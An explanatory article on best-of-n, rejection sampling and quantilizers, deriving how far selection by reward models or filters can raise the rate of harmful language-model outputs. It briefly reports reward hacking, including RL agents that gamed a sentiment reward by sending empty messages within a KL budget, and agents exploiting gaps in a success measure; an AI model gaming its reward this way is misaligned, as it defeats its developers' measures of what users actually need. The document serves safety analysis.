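# Safety guarantees of best-of-n and rejection sampling against reward models

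## How a reward model or a filter selects among sampled outputs

Best-of-n sampling and rejection sampling are ways to get better answers from a language model without changing it. In both, the model produces several outputs for the same prompt, and a second program chooses among them. This program may be a reward model, which scores each output, or a filter, which accepts or rejects each one. Developers use these methods to raise accuracy on hard problems, keep dangerous text away from users, and select examples for further training. The safety of the chosen output depends as much on the model that generated the candidates as on the program that chose among them.

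### Sampling and scoring

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and draws one at random according to those probabilities, so two runs on the same prompt usually give different texts. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens. For a fixed prompt, the model therefore assigns a probability to every possible output, and these probabilities, before any selection, form the base distribution. If one in a hundred draws contains dangerous advice, the harm rate on that prompt, written p, is 0.01.

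A reward model is usually itself a language model, altered to put out a number instead of text. To train one on human preferences, developers collect pairs of outputs for the same prompt and have people mark the better of each pair. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, name the usual training objective, which goes back to the statisticians Bradley and Terry. It turns a difference in score into a predicted choice. If one output scores r(y) and another r(y′), the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

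1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′)))

Two outputs with equal scores are each predicted to be chosen half the time, while an output that leads by one point is predicted to be chosen 73% of the time, and one that leads by two points 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to fit these predictions to the recorded choices as closely as possible. The predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so adding ten to every score for a prompt doesn't change them. Jacobson and colleagues point out that raw scores therefore can't be compared across prompts. A score of 3 might be the best available on one prompt and the worst on another, so a fixed cut-off on raw scores is a poor test of whether an output is good enough.

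Designers care about what Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, call the true reward, such as whether a proof is correct or how helpful a reply is. Nobody choosing among outputs can observe the true reward directly, so the reward model's score serves as an estimate of it, called a proxy reward. The two differ because raters overlook mistakes and because even a large set of comparisons covers only a small fraction of what a language model can write. Huang and colleagues measure the gap as the squared difference between the two rewards, averaged over the base distribution. A reward model can have a very small average error and still be badly wrong about outputs that appear once in ten thousand draws, because those outputs hardly affect the average.

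Some scores are too coarse to rank with. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) plots the scores that a judging model gave to 180 runs by software agents on 36 tasks where some runs succeeded and others failed. Of these scores, 139 lie between 0.45 and 0.55. A rule that selects the highest-scoring run will still choose one even when the scores barely differ.

A filter accepts or rejects each output instead of ranking them. It may run a program against unit tests or be a classifier with a threshold. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, treat a safety filter as a learned score between 0 and 1 and accept every output at or above a chosen value. Such a filter is also a proxy, so it can accept a harmful output, which is called a false acceptance. If no candidate passes, the procedure abstains, meaning it returns nothing.

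### One prompt, three procedures

Suppose someone asks how to clear a blocked kitchen drain, and the model produces the four outputs below in this order. All the numbers are invented. Neither the reward model nor the filter has access to the last column.

| Draw | Output | Proxy reward | Filter score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bleach followed by an acid cleaner, in crisp numbered steps | 2.6 | 0.35 | −5 |
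| 2 | One line: try a plunger | 1.2 | 0.97 | 1 |
| 3 | Plunger, then a drain snake, with instructions | 1.9 | 0.94 | 3 |
| 4 | A long, friendly guide that ends by adding vinegar to bleach | 2.3 | 0.82 | −4 |

Bleach mixed with an acid gives off chlorine gas, so draws 1 and 4 are harmful. The filter's threshold is 0.8.

**Best-of-n** draws n independent outputs from the base distribution, scores each with the reward model and returns the one with the highest score. With n = 4, it returns draw 1, the bleach recipe. Draw 1 scores 1.4 points higher than draw 2, which corresponds to a prediction that about 80% of raters would prefer it. That might be true of raters who did not recognize the chemical hazard.

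*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact formula for the distribution that best-of-n produces from the base distribution. Let F(y) be the probability that a single draw scores at or below output y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly below. The winner scores at or below y only if all n draws do, which has probability F(y)ⁿ. Likewise, it scores strictly below y with probability F⁻(y)ⁿ. If no two outputs tie, best-of-n therefore returns y with probability F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ. In the paper's smallest example, two outputs are equally likely, and best-of-n returns the worse one only when every draw produces it, which has probability 1/2ⁿ, or 1/16 for n = 4.

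**Rejection sampling with a pass/fail filter** draws outputs one at a time and returns the first that passes. It does not use the proxy reward. In the example, draw 1 fails with a score of 0.35 and draw 2 passes, so the user reads draw 2's one line about a plunger, and draws 3 and 4 are not made. If a single draw passes with probability q, the procedure needs 1/q draws on average. It divides the original probability of each passing output by q, so these outputs keep their relative odds.

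A filter can accept outputs probabilistically instead of applying a fixed threshold. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) describes a test that accepts each sampled output with a probability computed from how likely the model was to produce it. With suitable acceptance probabilities, the accepted outputs follow a target distribution exactly.

**Filtering followed by ranking** draws n outputs, discards those that fail the filter and returns the one with the highest proxy reward among the rest, abstaining if none is left. Here the filter removes draw 1, and the procedure returns draw 4, a false acceptance, because its proxy reward is 2.3, compared with 1.9 for draw 3 and 1.2 for draw 2. Rejection sampling avoided this error by luck, since draw 4 would have been the first to pass one time in three if the same four outputs had arrived in random order. Ranking returns draw 4 in any order.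 No procedure returned draw 3, which has the highest true reward of the four.

### Where developers use selection

Laboratories select among sampled outputs at inference time mainly for hard problems whose solutions are easier to check than to find. *Claude's extended thinking* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an experiment in which a learned scoring model chose among the equivalent of 256 independent attempts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet at each question of GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The score reached 84.8%, though the released product did not include the method. Seven months later, Anthropic reported a headline result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. It sampled several attempts in parallel, discarded patches that broke the visible tests, and used an internal scoring model to choose among the rest. The score was 82.0%, compared with 77.2%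 without the parallel attempts.

Google DeepMind (2026) built a mathematics agent, Aletheia, around a verifier that looks for flaws in candidate solutions. The company says the agent saved researchers time because it could abstain, reporting failure instead of returning a solution.

Deployed products routinely use safety filters. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions classifiers that make it much harder for users to obtain harmful help, but its jailbreak tests (attempts to talk the model out of its refusals) were deliberately run without them. The test results therefore describe the base distribution under attack, to which the deployed system adds a filter.

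Developers also select outputs to train on. For *Marathoner* (2026), researchers ran the model Kimi K3 on 53,000 tasks, kept the 40,820 runs whose results passed every unit test, and fine-tuned a much smaller model on them. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) reports generating four candidate lines of reasoning per question and filtering them by final answer and other criteria, which left about a million training examples. NVIDIA's report *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes using a content-safety classifier to filter answers to unsafe prompts before training the model on them.

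The terminology in these reports is loose. For example, *C2* (2026) uses "rejection sampling" to mean best-of-n with n = 8, followed by fine-tuning on the selected outputs. Its experiment also indicates how much the choice of reward model matters. Replacing one reward model with another raised the trained model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, from 39.3% to 41.3%.

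Unit tests are a proxy for true reward, though for many purposes a close one. A program can pass its tests without doing the job. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes an audit of passing runs for reward hacking, in which the proxy reward rises while the true reward falls. Developers worry more about learned scores. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek kept neural reward models out of the reinforcement learning behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero because it feared reward hacking, and relied on fixed rules for accuracy and format.

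### Two senses of "safe"

A selection procedure can be called safe if it has a low probability of returning a harmful output, which requires a rule for deciding which outputs count as harmful. It can also be called safe if the average harm of the outputs it returns is low. Each output is then assigned a harm value, which is zero for a harmless output and increases with the severity of the damage.

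If every harmful output has a cost of exactly 1, the expected cost equals the probability of harm. Otherwise the two can differ widely. Suppose one system gives a mildly rude reply, with a cost of 1, in one draw out of ten, and another gives a catastrophic reply, with a cost of 1,000, in one draw out of ten thousand. Both have an expected cost of 0.1. The first is a thousand times as likely to produce a harmful output, but most people would fear the second more.

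Some papers judge safety by individual outputs, and others by an average. Wachi and colleagues study a hard filter and count a failure whenever an unsafe output passes it and becomes the final answer. They contrast this with work by Chittepu and colleagues (2026), who choose outputs subject to a limit on expected cost. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) also uses an average. It filters token by token, removing continuations whose expected safety falls below a threshold, and proves that the finished output's expected safety is at least as high as the base model's on every prompt.

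Average reward is a different quantity from either, and a poor guide to both, because good outputs can pay for bad ones. Take a prompt with three possible outputs:

| Output | Base probability | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dull | 89% | 1 | 1 |
| Good | 10% | 2 | 5 |
| Harmful | 1% | 3 | −5 |

The reward model correctly scores the good output above the dull one but wrongly scores the harmful one highest. A single draw has an average true reward of 1.34. Best-of-4 returns the dull output only if all four draws are dull, which has probability 0.89⁴, or 62.7%. It avoids the harmful output only if none of the four draws is harmful, which has probability 0.99⁴, or 96.1%. It therefore returns the good output with probability 33.3% and the harmful one with probability 3.9%, and the average true reward rises to 2.10.

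Selection has raised the average true reward, not just a proxy for it, but it has also made harm almost four times as likely. If the harmful output carries a loss of 5, the expected loss has risen from 0.05 to 0.20.

### What the base distribution passes on

These procedures only select among outputs sampled from the base distribution. However good the reward model is, they can never return an output to which that distribution gives zero probability, and an output with a probability of one in a million takes a million draws on average to appear for the first time. This is also a familiar obstacle when sampling is used to get better answers. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) notes that once parallel sampling has solved the easy problems, solving each further problem often takes exponentially more computation.

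The same limit helps safety, because no selection rule can return a harmful output that the model cannot produce. Real models usually do produce harmful outputs at some low rate, though, and selection changes that rate. In the three-output example, the reward model ranked the harmful output first, and four draws raised its probability from 1% to 3.9%. If the reward model had ranked it last, it would have been returned only when all four draws produced it, which has a probability of one in a hundred million. The density ratio, an output's probability after selection divided by its probability before, is 3.9 in the first case and one millionth in the second, even though the base distribution and the number of draws are the same.

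In its April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI generally treats the model's safety results as "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model run with additional parallel computation. It tests Pro separately where it judges that this setting could materially change the risk. If such a system works by selecting among outputs, applying the original results to it assumes that selection keeps a low harm rate low. How far that assumption holds depends on which properties of the base distribution carry over to the selected output, and on how much the selection rule can increase the harm rate.

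## How far selection can raise the chance of a harmful output

Best-of-n can return a harmful output only if at least one of its n draws is harmful. A single draw is harmless with probability 1 − p, so n independent draws are all harmless with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The harm rate after selection is therefore at most

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ np

This limit holds for any reward model, even one that an attacker built to prefer harmful text, because the reward model can only select from the same n draws.

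| Base harm rate p | Limit at n = 4 | Limit at n = 100 | Limit at n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.000004 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| 0.01 | 0.039 | 0.63 | above 0.999 |

If each of n independent draws has probability p of being harmful, the upper limit on the chance that the selected output is harmful grows roughly in proportion to n while np is far below 1. The limit reaches about 63% when n equals 1/p and approaches certainty as n increases further. A developer who can tolerate harm in one reply out of 10,000 can take 100 draws if p is one in a million, but only one draw if p is one in 10,000.

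### The limit on each output

The same reasoning works output by output. The formula for best-of-n in the previous section, F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ, factors into

(F(y) − F⁻(y)) × (F(y)ⁿ⁻¹ + F(y)ⁿ⁻²F⁻(y) + … + F⁻(y)ⁿ⁻¹)

If no two outputs tie, the first factor is the base probability of y, so the second is its density ratio. The second factor is a sum of n terms, each a product of probabilities and so at most 1, so the density ratio can't exceed n. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, use this form to estimate density ratios when only a model's outputs are available. The estimate requires only the share of sampled outputs that score below y and the share that score no higher than y. For the harmful output in the earlier three-output example, the second factor with four draws is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³, or about 3.94.

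Ties complicate the formula, but the limit still holds because a selection rule can return y only if y is among the n draws. The probability of that is at most n times y's base probability.

A cap on every output's density ratio also limits average harm. Average harm is the sum of each output's probability times its harm score, and since no score is negative, the sum can rise at most n-fold. For the earlier system with rare catastrophic replies, best-of-100 could raise average harm from 0.1 to at most 10. The argument doesn't apply to average true reward, where good outputs offset bad ones.

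### Between the best and the worst case

Best-of-n is most likely to return a harmful output when every harmful output scores higher than every harmless one, because a single harmful draw is then enough. If harmful outputs always score lowest, best-of-n returns one only when all n draws are harmful, so the chance falls to pⁿ, where p is the chance that a single draw is harmful. If scores are unrelated to harm, the chance stays at p.

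Where a real reward model falls in this range depends on where it ranks the harmful outputs. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) assumes that there are so many possible outputs that ties and repeats hardly matter. The density ratio is then nQⁿ⁻¹, where Q is the share of base draws that score below the output. At n = 100, this ratio exceeds 1 only for the top 4.5% of the ranking, and outputs ranked lower become rarer.

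Suppose that 1% of outputs are harmful and that the reward model ranks them between the 98th and 99th percentiles. Best-of-100 then returns a harmful output with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰ − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 23%. If they rank between the 90th and 91st percentiles instead, the probability is about 0.005%. The reward model still scores harmful outputs higher than 90% of all outputs in this second case, but selection makes them about 200 times rarer than in a single draw. With many draws, the chance of a harmful output therefore depends almost entirely on the reward model's mistakes at the very top of the ranking.

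A low average error doesn't rule out such mistakes. Wachi and colleagues construct a case with two outputs, in which the harmful one has base probability ε and best-of-n returns it with probability exactly 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.01, about 460 draws make a harmful answer 99% likely. The reward model's root-mean-square error shrinks in proportion to √ε. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that, with 10,000 outputs per query, Llama-3.1-8B produced at least one harmful output for 74% of 313 harmful queries, compared with 1.6% with a single output.

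The limit np holds even when draws are dependent, as long as each one, taken alone, follows the base distribution. The tighter limit 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ also requires independence. Neither limit covers procedures in which earlier candidates influence later ones, and Wachi and colleagues also exclude beam search and tree search from their results.

### Drawing until one output passes

The limit for rejection sampling doesn't depend on how many draws a run takes. Let a be the acceptance rate, the share of draws from the base distribution that pass the test. Write b(y) for the base probability of output y, and t(y) for the probability that the test accepts y when it comes up. The first draw is y and passes with probability b(y)t(y). With probability 1 − a the first draw fails, and the procedure starts again. The total probability of returning y is

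b(y)t(y) × (1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + …) = b(y)t(y)/a

Since t(y) is at most 1, no output's probability rises more than 1/a-fold, and the harm rate after selection is at most p/a.

Drawing again after a rejection does not change the distribution of accepted outputs, because each new draw comes from the same base distribution, is checked by the same test, and is unaffected by the rejected outputs. An output that passes on the fiftieth attempt is no more likely to be harmful than one that passes on the first. This would not hold if the developer loosened the test after several failures or showed the model its rejected attempts.

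Rejection sampling can raise the harm rate most when its test accepts few draws. A test that accepts half of all draws can at most double the harm rate, even if it passes every harmful output. One that accepts 1% can raise it from one in a million to one in 10,000, the same limit as for best-of-100. If the acceptance rate a is no larger than the original harm rate p, the limit guarantees nothing, because every accepted output could be harmful. These figures assume the worst possible test, and one that rejects most harmful outputs does much better.

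Because practical systems can't draw forever, the version that Huang and colleagues use stops after a fixed number of rejections and returns one more draw without testing it. Its output distribution is therefore a mixture of the accepted distribution and the base distribution. Neither has a density ratio above 1/a, so the mixture doesn't either.

### KL divergence

Much of the research on alignment measures how far a policy (a rule that assigns probabilities to outputs) has moved from the base distribution by an average. The KL divergence takes the logarithm of each output's density ratio and averages it over the selected outputs:

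KL = Σ s(y) log(s(y)/b(y))

Here s(y) is the probability of y after selection. The divergence is in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when selection leaves every output's probability unchanged.

The standard formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n from the original sampling distribution is log n − (n − 1)/n. The derivation gives every draw its percentile u in the reward ranking, from 0 to 1. At percentile u, the ratio of the winner's density to that of a single draw is nuⁿ⁻¹, with logarithm log n + (n − 1) log u. The winner's log u averages −1/n, and substituting that gives the formula.

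Beirami and colleagues proved that this expression is only an upper bound on the KL divergence, although many papers had used it as the exact value. With two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when every output is very improbable. If no output has base probability above δ, the gap is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. The formula is less accurate on prompts to which a model gives few distinct answers, such as "What is the capital of France?" Beirami and colleagues found it loose on such prompts for Gemma 9B even at about 20 draws.

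Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, derives the same bound from the general principle that applying the same rule to two random quantities can't increase the KL divergence between them. Turning a continuous range of percentiles into a limited set of outputs merges some percentiles, which can lower the divergence but not raise it. The bound is exact when scores vary continuously and no two outputs have the same score.

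Beirami and colleagues also show that the win rate of best-of-n is at most n/(n + 1). The win rate is the probability that the selected output scores higher than a fresh draw from the base distribution, with ties counting half. If there are no ties, each of the n + 1 draws is equally likely to score highest, so the fresh draw beats the other n with probability 1/(n + 1). For best-of-100, the bounds are 3.6 nats of KL divergence and a win rate of 99%.

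### Why a KL limit is a weak guarantee against rare harm

Take a harm with p = 0.000001 and a policy about which a developer knows only that its KL divergence from the base distribution is at most 3.6 nats. The worst such policy raises all harmful outputs by one common factor and lowers all harmless ones by another. If it returns a harmful output with probability h, its KL divergence is

h log(h/p) + (1 − h) log((1 − h)/(1 − p))

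Suppose the base model produces a harmful output with probability one in a million. A KL limit of 3.6 nats would allow that probability to rise to about 0.31. Best-of-100 satisfies the same limit, but it can multiply the probability of any output by at most 100, so its harm rate is at most 0.0001. The bound from KL alone is about 3,000 times weaker.

The logarithm accounts for the difference. The logarithm of a 310,000-fold increase in the chance of harm is 12.6, and multiplying by h brings that below 4. Making the harm rarer in the base model barely helps. If p were one in a trillion instead of one in a million, a policy within 3.6 nats could still return a harmful output about 15% of the time.

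A common shortcut is Pinsker's inequality, which *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) applies to the rate of unsafe answers. If the KL divergence is κ nats, the rate can change by at most √(κ/2). This bound permits a change of 100 percentage points at κ = 2, and 10 points even at κ = 0.02. The exact calculation gives a tighter bound, but at κ = 0.02 it still allows the probability of a harmful output to rise from one in a million to about 0.3%. The same paper notes that a KL limit applies only under the conditions in which the divergence was measured, so a penalty computed with a safety guardrail in the prompt doesn't limit the change in chat without the guardrail.

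The chi-squared divergence lies between the two measures. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) defines it as the average of (density ratio − 1)² over the base distribution. Squaring gives large ratios far more weight than a logarithm does. Mroueh bounds this divergence for best-of-n by (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), or about 49 at n = 100. Wachi and colleagues show that a chi-squared divergence of χ² can change a base harm rate of p by at most √(χ²p(1 − p)). Their proof covers selection among outputs that have passed a safety filter, but the same argument applies to the base distribution.

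The table compares what each limit permits. All four describe best-of-100.

| Known limit | Highest harm rate if p = 0.000001 | Highest harm rate if p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence at most 3.6 nats | 0.31 | 0.87 |
| Chi-squared divergence at most 49 | 0.007 | 0.71 |
| No density ratio above 100 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Choice among 100 independent draws | 0.0001 | 0.63 |

The limits differ by orders of magnitude when the harm is rare (small p), because the density-ratio limit shrinks in proportion to p, the chi-squared limit roughly in proportion to the square root of p, and the KL limit only in proportion to 1/log(1/p). When the harm is common, the limits are similar and none is low enough to be reassuring.

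In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) trained agents that exploited this slack. The agents wrote a teacher's lines in a chat with a student, whose lines came from the Mixtral base model, and were rewarded for positive sentiment in the student's replies. Each agent had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. The agents learned to send empty messages, and did so more consistently with the larger budget. The student then tended to reply with nothing, which the sentiment model scored as neutral.

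The agents used most of the budget on the first few messages. Once both sides had fallen silent, the base model predicted more silence, so staying silent used almost none of the budget. An automated judge preferred the base model's conversations 85% of the time against the 10-nat agents and 89% against the 20-nat agents. The experiment analyzed only three agents at each budget, and silence is far from catastrophic. But it does show that a budget that looks tight per token, such as 10 nats over 256 tokens (about 0.04 nats per token), can allow a complete change of behavior.

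Cohen and colleagues still prefer KL divergence to total variation distance, which measures the largest change in the probability of any event. Unlike a limit on total variation, a finite KL divergence guarantees that whatever is impossible under the base distribution stays impossible.

### The policy that KL-regularized training aims for

Developers often train a model to maximize its average proxy reward minus a penalty of β times its KL divergence from the base model. The optimal policy multiplies the base probability of each output y by e^(r(y)/β), where r(y) is the proxy reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Training only approximates this policy, but the optimum shows how much change from the base model the penalty allows.

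Suppose that harmful outputs have p = 0.000001 and a proxy reward of 10, while all other outputs have a reward of 0. With β = 1, the factor for harmful outputs is e¹⁰, about 22,000, and the harm rate becomes 2.2%. With β = 0.5, the factor is e²⁰ and the harm rate is 99.8%. At β = 1, the KL divergence is only 0.19 nats, the same as the bound for best-of-2. Best-of-2 could at most double the harm rate, whereas the β = 1 policy raises it more than 20,000-fold.

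Huang and colleagues describe how the density ratio of the exponentially weighted policy can grow exponentially in R/β, where R is the range of the proxy reward. To reproduce a density ratio of M exactly, rejection sampling can accept at most 1/M of its draws, so the expected number of draws can also grow exponentially.

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. Raising the harmful outputs' reward from 10 to 1,000 would not change its choices, because those outputs already ranked first. In the exponentially weighted policy, a larger lead can make those outputs much more likely.

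### Win rate and harm

Gui and colleagues found the policy with the highest win rate over the base model at each level of KL divergence. The policy again weights outputs exponentially, but by their rank Q instead of their raw score. It multiplies each base probability by e^(cQ), where the constant c sets the divergence. Best-of-n's win rate is within one percentage point of this optimum for every n, with the widest gap at n = 2. Because ranks never exceed 1, the optimal policy also limits how much any output's probability can rise, to about 101-fold at the KL divergence of best-of-100.

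This is a strong result about preference, but it implies little about harm. The same ranking selects the output and determines wins, so a harmful output that a faulty reward model ranks first counts as a win over every other output. Even with a perfect judge, rare harms barely affect the win rate. If selection raises a harm rate from one in a million to one in 10,000, those outputs can change the win rate by no more than about 0.01 percentage points. Sriraman and Block similarly observe that the examples in which best-of-n performs poorly on average reward rely on improbable outputs with extreme rewards, which hardly affect the win rate.

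KL divergence is also a doubtful measure of other changes in a model's behavior. Gui and colleagues note that policies with the same divergence can behave very differently. In their experiments with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, some standard training methods nearly doubled average reply length to reach a comparable win rate, and the estimated KL divergence didn't reflect these large differences.

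At the same KL divergence, rejection sampling can limit increases in an output's probability more tightly than best-of-n, but with a slightly lower win rate. Beirami and colleagues analyze a version that draws until an output's proxy reward reaches a threshold. When outputs are numerous and scores don't tie, a threshold that accepts a fraction a of draws gives a KL divergence of log(1/a) and a win rate of 1 − a/2. To match the 3.6 nats of best-of-100, the threshold must accept about 2.7% of draws. The win rate is then 98.7%, compared with 99.0% for best-of-100, but no output's probability rises more than 37-fold, compared with up to 100-fold. No policy with the same KL divergence can have a lower cap, because KL divergence is an average of log density ratios and can't exceed the logarithm of the largest ratio.

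## Quantilizers and their link to best-of-n

If a proxy-reward threshold accepts only the top fraction q of base draws, rejection sampling returns a random member of that fraction. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed this rule in 2015 as a general design for AI agents and called it a quantilizer.

Taylor was concerned about agents that always choose the action with the highest expected utility, meaning the highest average score on some measure of success. The measure may leave out things that people care about, and the top-scoring action may exploit the omission. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced the proposal, gives the example of an agent that must make money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash. Another system might lower cancer rates by raising the rate of a different terminal illness. People rarely choose such plans, so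 a system that picks at random among the better plans a person might choose would rarely choose them either.

Quantilizing resembles satisficing, or settling for any action that is good enough. A familiar objection to satisficers is that one might build a maximizer, since a maximizer would certainly meet the threshold. This is less of a problem for quantilizers. If handing the task to a maximizer has a base probability of one in a million, a quantilizer that picks from the top 1% does so at most once in 10,000 times. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the related doubt that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep its rule when it modifies itself or builds other agents. This matters more for agents that can do those things than for a model that only writes one reply.

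### Definition and a worked example

A q-quantilizer ranks all outputs by proxy reward and adds up their base probabilities from the top until the total reaches q. It divides the base probability of each output wholly inside this top fraction by q, assigns the remaining probability to the output on the boundary, and assigns zero to everything below it. Because the fraction is measured by base probability, a hundred rewordings of one bad idea count only as much as their combined base probability.

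At q = 1, the quantilizer is the base distribution. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) calls this case imitation because its base distributions come from human demonstrations. As q approaches zero, the quantilizer approaches plain optimization over the outputs the base distribution can produce.

The earlier prompt with three possible outputs shows what happens in between. The dull, good and harmful outputs had proxy rewards of 1, 2 and 3 and true rewards of 1, 5 and −5.

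| q | Dull | Good | Harmful | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 10% | 1% | 1.12 | 1.34 |
| 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% | 1.24 | 1.68 |
| 0.2 | 45% | 50% | 5% | 1.60 | 2.70 |
| 0.1 | 0% | 90% | 10% | 2.10 | 4.00 |
| 0.05 | 0% | 80% | 20% | 2.20 | 3.00 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 3.00 | −5.00 |

At q = 0.1, the quantilizer returns the harmful output 10% of the time and the good output 90% of the time. Best-of-10 on the same prompt returns the harmful output almost as often (9.6%), but it also returns the dull output 31% of the time, and its average true reward is only 2.80.

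### Taylor's two theorems

Let c(y) be a hidden cost, any non-negative number that measures the damage the proxy reward leaves out for output y. Taylor's first theorem limits the average cost after selection, for a quantilizer's probabilities s(y) and base probabilities b(y):

Σ s(y)c(y) ≤ (1/q) × Σ b(y)c(y)

A q-quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, because its density ratio to the base distribution never exceeds 1/q. For example, the limit is ten times for a 0.1-quantilizer and a hundred times for a 0.01-quantilizer. The n-fold limit on expected harm for best-of-n follows from the same kind of cap, with n in place of 1/q.

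Because the theorem covers every non-negative cost function, it limits both the probability of harm, to at most p/q, and the average harm. A designer can rely on it without knowing what the proxy reward has missed. In the example, if the harmful output has a cost of 5 and the others have a cost of 0, the expected cost rises from 0.05 at q = 1 to 0.50 at q = 0.1, a tenfold increase, which is the largest the theorem allows.

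Taylor's second theorem shows that no rule with this protection against every cost function achieves a higher average proxy reward than the q-quantilizer. This is because any such rule must keep every density ratio at or below 1/q. If it gave some output more than 1/q times its base probability, the expected value of a cost function that is positive only on that output would also rise more than 1/q-fold.

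Under that cap, the rule with the highest average score is the quantilizer, which gives the highest-scoring output as much probability as the cap allows, then the next, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1. Any other rule gives probability to a lower-scoring output while a higher-scoring one is still below its cap, so moving some of that probability to the higher-scoring output would raise the average.

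The same argument explains why the rule has to be random. Always returning the output at the 95th percentile is less safe than sampling from the top tenth, though it may look just as moderate. If that output has a base probability of one in a billion, the rule raises its probability a billionfold, and a hidden cost might fall on exactly that output. *Embedded Agency* compares random choice to taking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple, which is very likely safe even though nobody has inspected the apples.

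The quantilizer is optimal when the designer knows only that the base distribution has a low expected cost. A designer who also knew how the reward model's errors were distributed could do better, and the best rule might then be to pick one fixed percentile or to leave out the very top of the ranking.

### Best-of-n is a quantilizer with a random q

*Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (2026) starts its analysis of best-of-n by replacing each draw's score with its percentile in the base distribution. If no two outputs tie and each has a negligible base probability, these percentiles are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

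Best-of-n works like a quantilizer whose q is determined by the second-highest of the n draws. If that draw is at percentile v of the base distribution, the highest draw is equally likely to fall at any percentile between v and 1. The highest draw is therefore a random draw from the top 1 − v of the base distribution, which is what a quantilizer with q = 1 − v would return.

The distribution of q follows from a standard result. As *OrderGrad* (2026) states it, the jth-lowest of k independent uniform percentiles follows a Beta(j, k + 1 − j) distribution, one of a family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1. The runner-up is the (n − 1)th-lowest of n, so v follows Beta(n − 1, 2). Subtracting from 1 swaps the two parameters, which means that q follows Beta(2, n − 1), with density

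n(n − 1) × q × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻²

Averaging 1/q over this density cancels the factor of q and leaves the integral of n(n − 1)(1 − q)ⁿ⁻² from 0 to 1, which equals n. Applying Taylor's cost theorem at each q and averaging therefore gives best-of-n a worst-case factor of n, the same limit found by counting draws in the previous section.

A typical run of best-of-10 selects less strictly than a 0.1-quantilizer. The average q is 2/(n + 1), or 0.18, and q is above 0.1 in 74% of runs. But q falls below 0.05 in about 9% of runs, and those runs account for 37% of the average of 1/q. Best-of-10 therefore gives no better worst-case protection than the 0.1-quantilizer.

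The optimality theorem implies that this variation gives best-of-10 a lower average proxy reward than a 0.1-quantilizer. The best-of-10 winner has an average percentile of 10/11, or 0.909, while a 0.1-quantilizer draws evenly from the top tenth and so averages 0.95. The table adds two more rules for comparison.

| Rule | Worst-case factor | KL divergence (nats) | Average percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
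| Best-of-10 | 10 | 1.40 | 0.909 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 10 | 2.30 | 0.950 |
| Best-of-19 | 19 | 2.00 | 0.950 |
| 0.246-quantilizer | 4.1 | 1.40 | 0.877 |

Best-of-n needs 19 draws to match the quantilizer's average percentile, and by then its worst-case factor has almost doubled.

When the KL divergence is equal instead, at 1.40 nats, best-of-10 reaches a higher average percentile than the quantilizer. The average percentile is also the win rate against a fresh draw, so Gui and colleagues' result predicts this order. The better choice depends on whether the designer wants to limit an average change in the distribution or the largest increase in any output's probability.

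The two rules also change the probability of a harmful output by different amounts, depending on its rank. Best-of-10 makes an output at the 95th percentile 6.3 times as likely, while the 0.1-quantilizer makes it ten times as likely. At the 85th percentile, best-of-10 makes an output 2.3 times as likely, while the quantilizer never returns it. At the 99.9th percentile, both factors are close to 10. If the reward model's worst mistakes are at the very top of the ranking, switching from best-of-10 to a 0.1-quantilizer therefore increases proxy reward but hardly improves safety.

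### Building a quantilizer from samples

A developer can't rank every possible output of a language model, so the top fraction has to be approximated. One method is to draw a large batch for the prompt, find the score that only a fraction q of the batch exceeds, and then draw new outputs until one exceeds that score. The second stage takes 1/q draws on average. A threshold set too high weakens the guarantee. If it accepts 5% of draws instead of the intended 10%, the worst-case factor rises from 10 to 20.

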